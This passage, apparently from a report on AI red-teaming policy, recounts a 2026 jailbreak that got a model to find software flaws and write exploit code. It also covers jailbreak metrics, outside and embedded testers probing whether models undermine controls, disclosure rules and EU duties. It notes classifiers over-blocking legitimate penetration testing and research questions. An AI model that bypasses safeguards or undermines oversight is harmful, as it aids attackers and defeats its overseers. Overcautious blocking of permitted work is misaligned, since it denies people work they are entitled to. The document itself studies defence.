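Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of that dispute. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

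The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A log in Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* shows he lost access at 9:59 p.m. the same day.

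The reported jailbreak triggered the order, but the public evidence doesn't show that it made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, and the order contained no details that outsiders could check. The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. She writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and needed several manual steps to turn the model's repairs into test scripts.

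Poor relations may also have contributed. Willison quotes an Axios article in which an unnamed source suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might resolve the matter. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a process that has no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies a recall.

The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a classifier trained to block the reported technique. Testers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the testers considered both extraordinarily strong.

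The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The fix therefore probably did more to satisfy the government than to keep dangerous help from attackers.

The episode also showed that Anthropic had few ways to restrict its product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Being able to switch off a single capability would be more useful than nationality checks in most emergencies, since a jailbreak works the same for citizens and foreigners.

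Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It says it will start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

### Measuring whether the program works

Each of these measures is useful, but a developer can improve any one of them without making the system safer.

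| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to first success | Requests an attacker sends before its first confirmed success | Depends heavily on luck and the attacker's skill |
| Time to detect | Time from the start of an attack to its discovery | Leaves out attacks nobody has discovered |
| Time to fix | Time from discovery to confirmed protection for every user | Looks short if the clock stops before the fix reaches users |
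| Success rate in real traffic | Share of detected attempts that succeed | Falls when more beginners try, even if skilled attackers do as well as before |
| False alarms | Share of harmless requests that the system blocks | An average hides customers whose work triggers most of the blocks |

Anthropic reports effort in hours rather than requests, but the problem is the same. In its 2025 public contest, the four successful testers needed an average of 50 hours. That average excludes everyone who failed, so a typical tester would need much longer. But a group of criminals needs only one success, and the fastest of the four took about 33 hours.

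Better monitoring can make the average time to detect an attack look worse. If a developer finds two attacks after one day each, the average is one day. If an improved search uncovers a third attack that began 100 days earlier, the average rises to 34 days. Developers should report such old attacks separately, or they will have an incentive not to search their records.

The measured time to fix can range from minutes to days, depending on which step counts as the end. Anthropic could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, but deploying it sometimes took days, and customers remain exposed until it is deployed. Changes seen in real traffic are also hard to attribute to one cause. In Anvil's results, the success rate fell while Anthropic was also improving other safeguards.

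When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose a system handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest would produce 95 correct warnings and about 5,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct, so if the system automatically banned every flagged user, most of those banned would be innocent.

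A single summary score can also mislead. MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, measures how far a model's share of safe answers falls when testers add publicly known jailbreaks. A model that drops from 99% to 90% loses nine points, while one that drops from 60% to 55% loses only five. The second model scores better on this measure but gives far more unsafe answers. MLCommons also reports the baseline, which readers need to interpret the difference. The test is also static, because the jailbreaks are already public.

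### What outside testers add

Developers choose which of these numbers to publish, so outsiders need enough access to check them. The US and UK governments have had some of the best access. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after release, under voluntary agreements. Anthropic gave them early safeguards, unprotected models, classifier scores, and internal documents about known weaknesses.

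Government testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of blocking that attack. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic credits long cooperation, with daily contact at critical times, for some of the more complex findings. Outsiders testing a finished product for a week would be less likely to make such findings.

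Public contests reach a wider range of people. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an October 2026 contest with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored it. New scenarios appeared each week, and contestants worked in simulated environments that Gray Swan monitored for escapes. The rules required a person to direct any AI agent a contestant used, so the contest didn't measure what a fully automated attacker could do.

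Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this testing. The best tester in the company's first contest, in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots, but testing an agent takes more technical skill. A contest with few successful attacks could therefore mean the models have improved or the contestants can no longer keep up. Gray Swan offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in new testers.

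#### Embedded assessors

In late 2026, some outside organizations began working inside AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. These tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its systems or whether its staff respond well to an alarm.

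Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to what its employees have. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

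The OpenAI assignments are narrow and short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception. Neither assignment involves searching for jailbreaks or prompt injections. Unless OpenAI renews it, the six-week review is closer to a long point-in-time evaluation than to continuous testing.

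OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise but welcomes the program and its choice of assessors.

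Outside evaluators with good access may still be unable to publish all their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgment. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

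### What independent researchers may publish

Researchers outside these programs usually have to follow the developer's rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. Participants get free access to a model with the latest safeguards. In return, they sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

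Secrecy makes sense while a biological jailbreak still works. It makes less sense after a fix, although parts of an old jailbreak may help someone build a new one. Under the current rules, a participant can't independently publish evidence that a fix took six months or failed. Anthropic could let participants publish the date of the report, the severity and the date of the confirmed fix without revealing the method.

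Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary software flaws in its systems, asks researchers who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each organization separately. This is a slow way to handle a jailbreak that works on many models, because each developer learns of it only if the researcher knows to contact it. A shared channel would warn all the developers at once, but it would also give more people access to working attacks.

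### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, including through documented adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The article doesn't set a testing schedule or a maximum attack success rate.

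The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release and, with some exceptions, to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. They also accept deadlines for a first report of a serious incident:

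| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---:|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A developer that takes nine days to recognize its own agents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, wouldn't miss the five-day deadline for that reason alone, so the rules encourage prompt reporting more than prompt detection. A jailbreak that a tester finds and reports wouldn't normally count as a serious incident either, because nobody has been harmed.

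The code is more favorable to outside researchers than Anthropic's bounty rules. Signatories agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against good-faith testing. They may delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in special cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. A bounty participant who signs a confidentiality agreement might not qualify as an evaluator under these terms, so the protection could depend on how a researcher gets access.

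### The costs of continuous testing

Monitoring reduces every customer's privacy to catch a few attackers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. Even 30 days may be too short for the threat that most concerns Anthropic, a weapons project that lasts months. A developer could keep warnings and account links for longer than full conversations, which would preserve some evidence of slow probing while exposing less of what customers wrote.

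Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, need many of the capabilities that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work until it can better identify trustworthy users. The Resilient Cyber article describes how its writer was moved to an older model for merely asking about research on jailbreaks. Vetting can restore access, but it may favor large organizations. Anthropic's vetting for biology examines an organization's legitimacy and security practices. If it vets security researchers the same way, a large company will pass more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

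Small companies may struggle to pay for regular tests. A weekly test would cost about $8,700 a year at $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated intrusion. Paying an engineer to check the results and fix the flaws would probably cost much more. A small company can save money by relying on the model developer's tests and testing only what it added, such as tools, permissions and connections to private data. Limiting what a compromised agent can do also leaves fewer dangerous combinations to test.

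Continuous testing also produces attack tools and records that are worth stealing. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason, but the records of its successful attacks need protection too. The average number of unfixed findings equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time to fix. A developer that finds ten working attacks a week and takes three weeks to fix each will have about 30 unfixed attacks on file at any time. If it cuts the repair time to one week, a thief would find only about ten that still work. Storing the records separately from the attacking model would prevent one break-in from exposing both.
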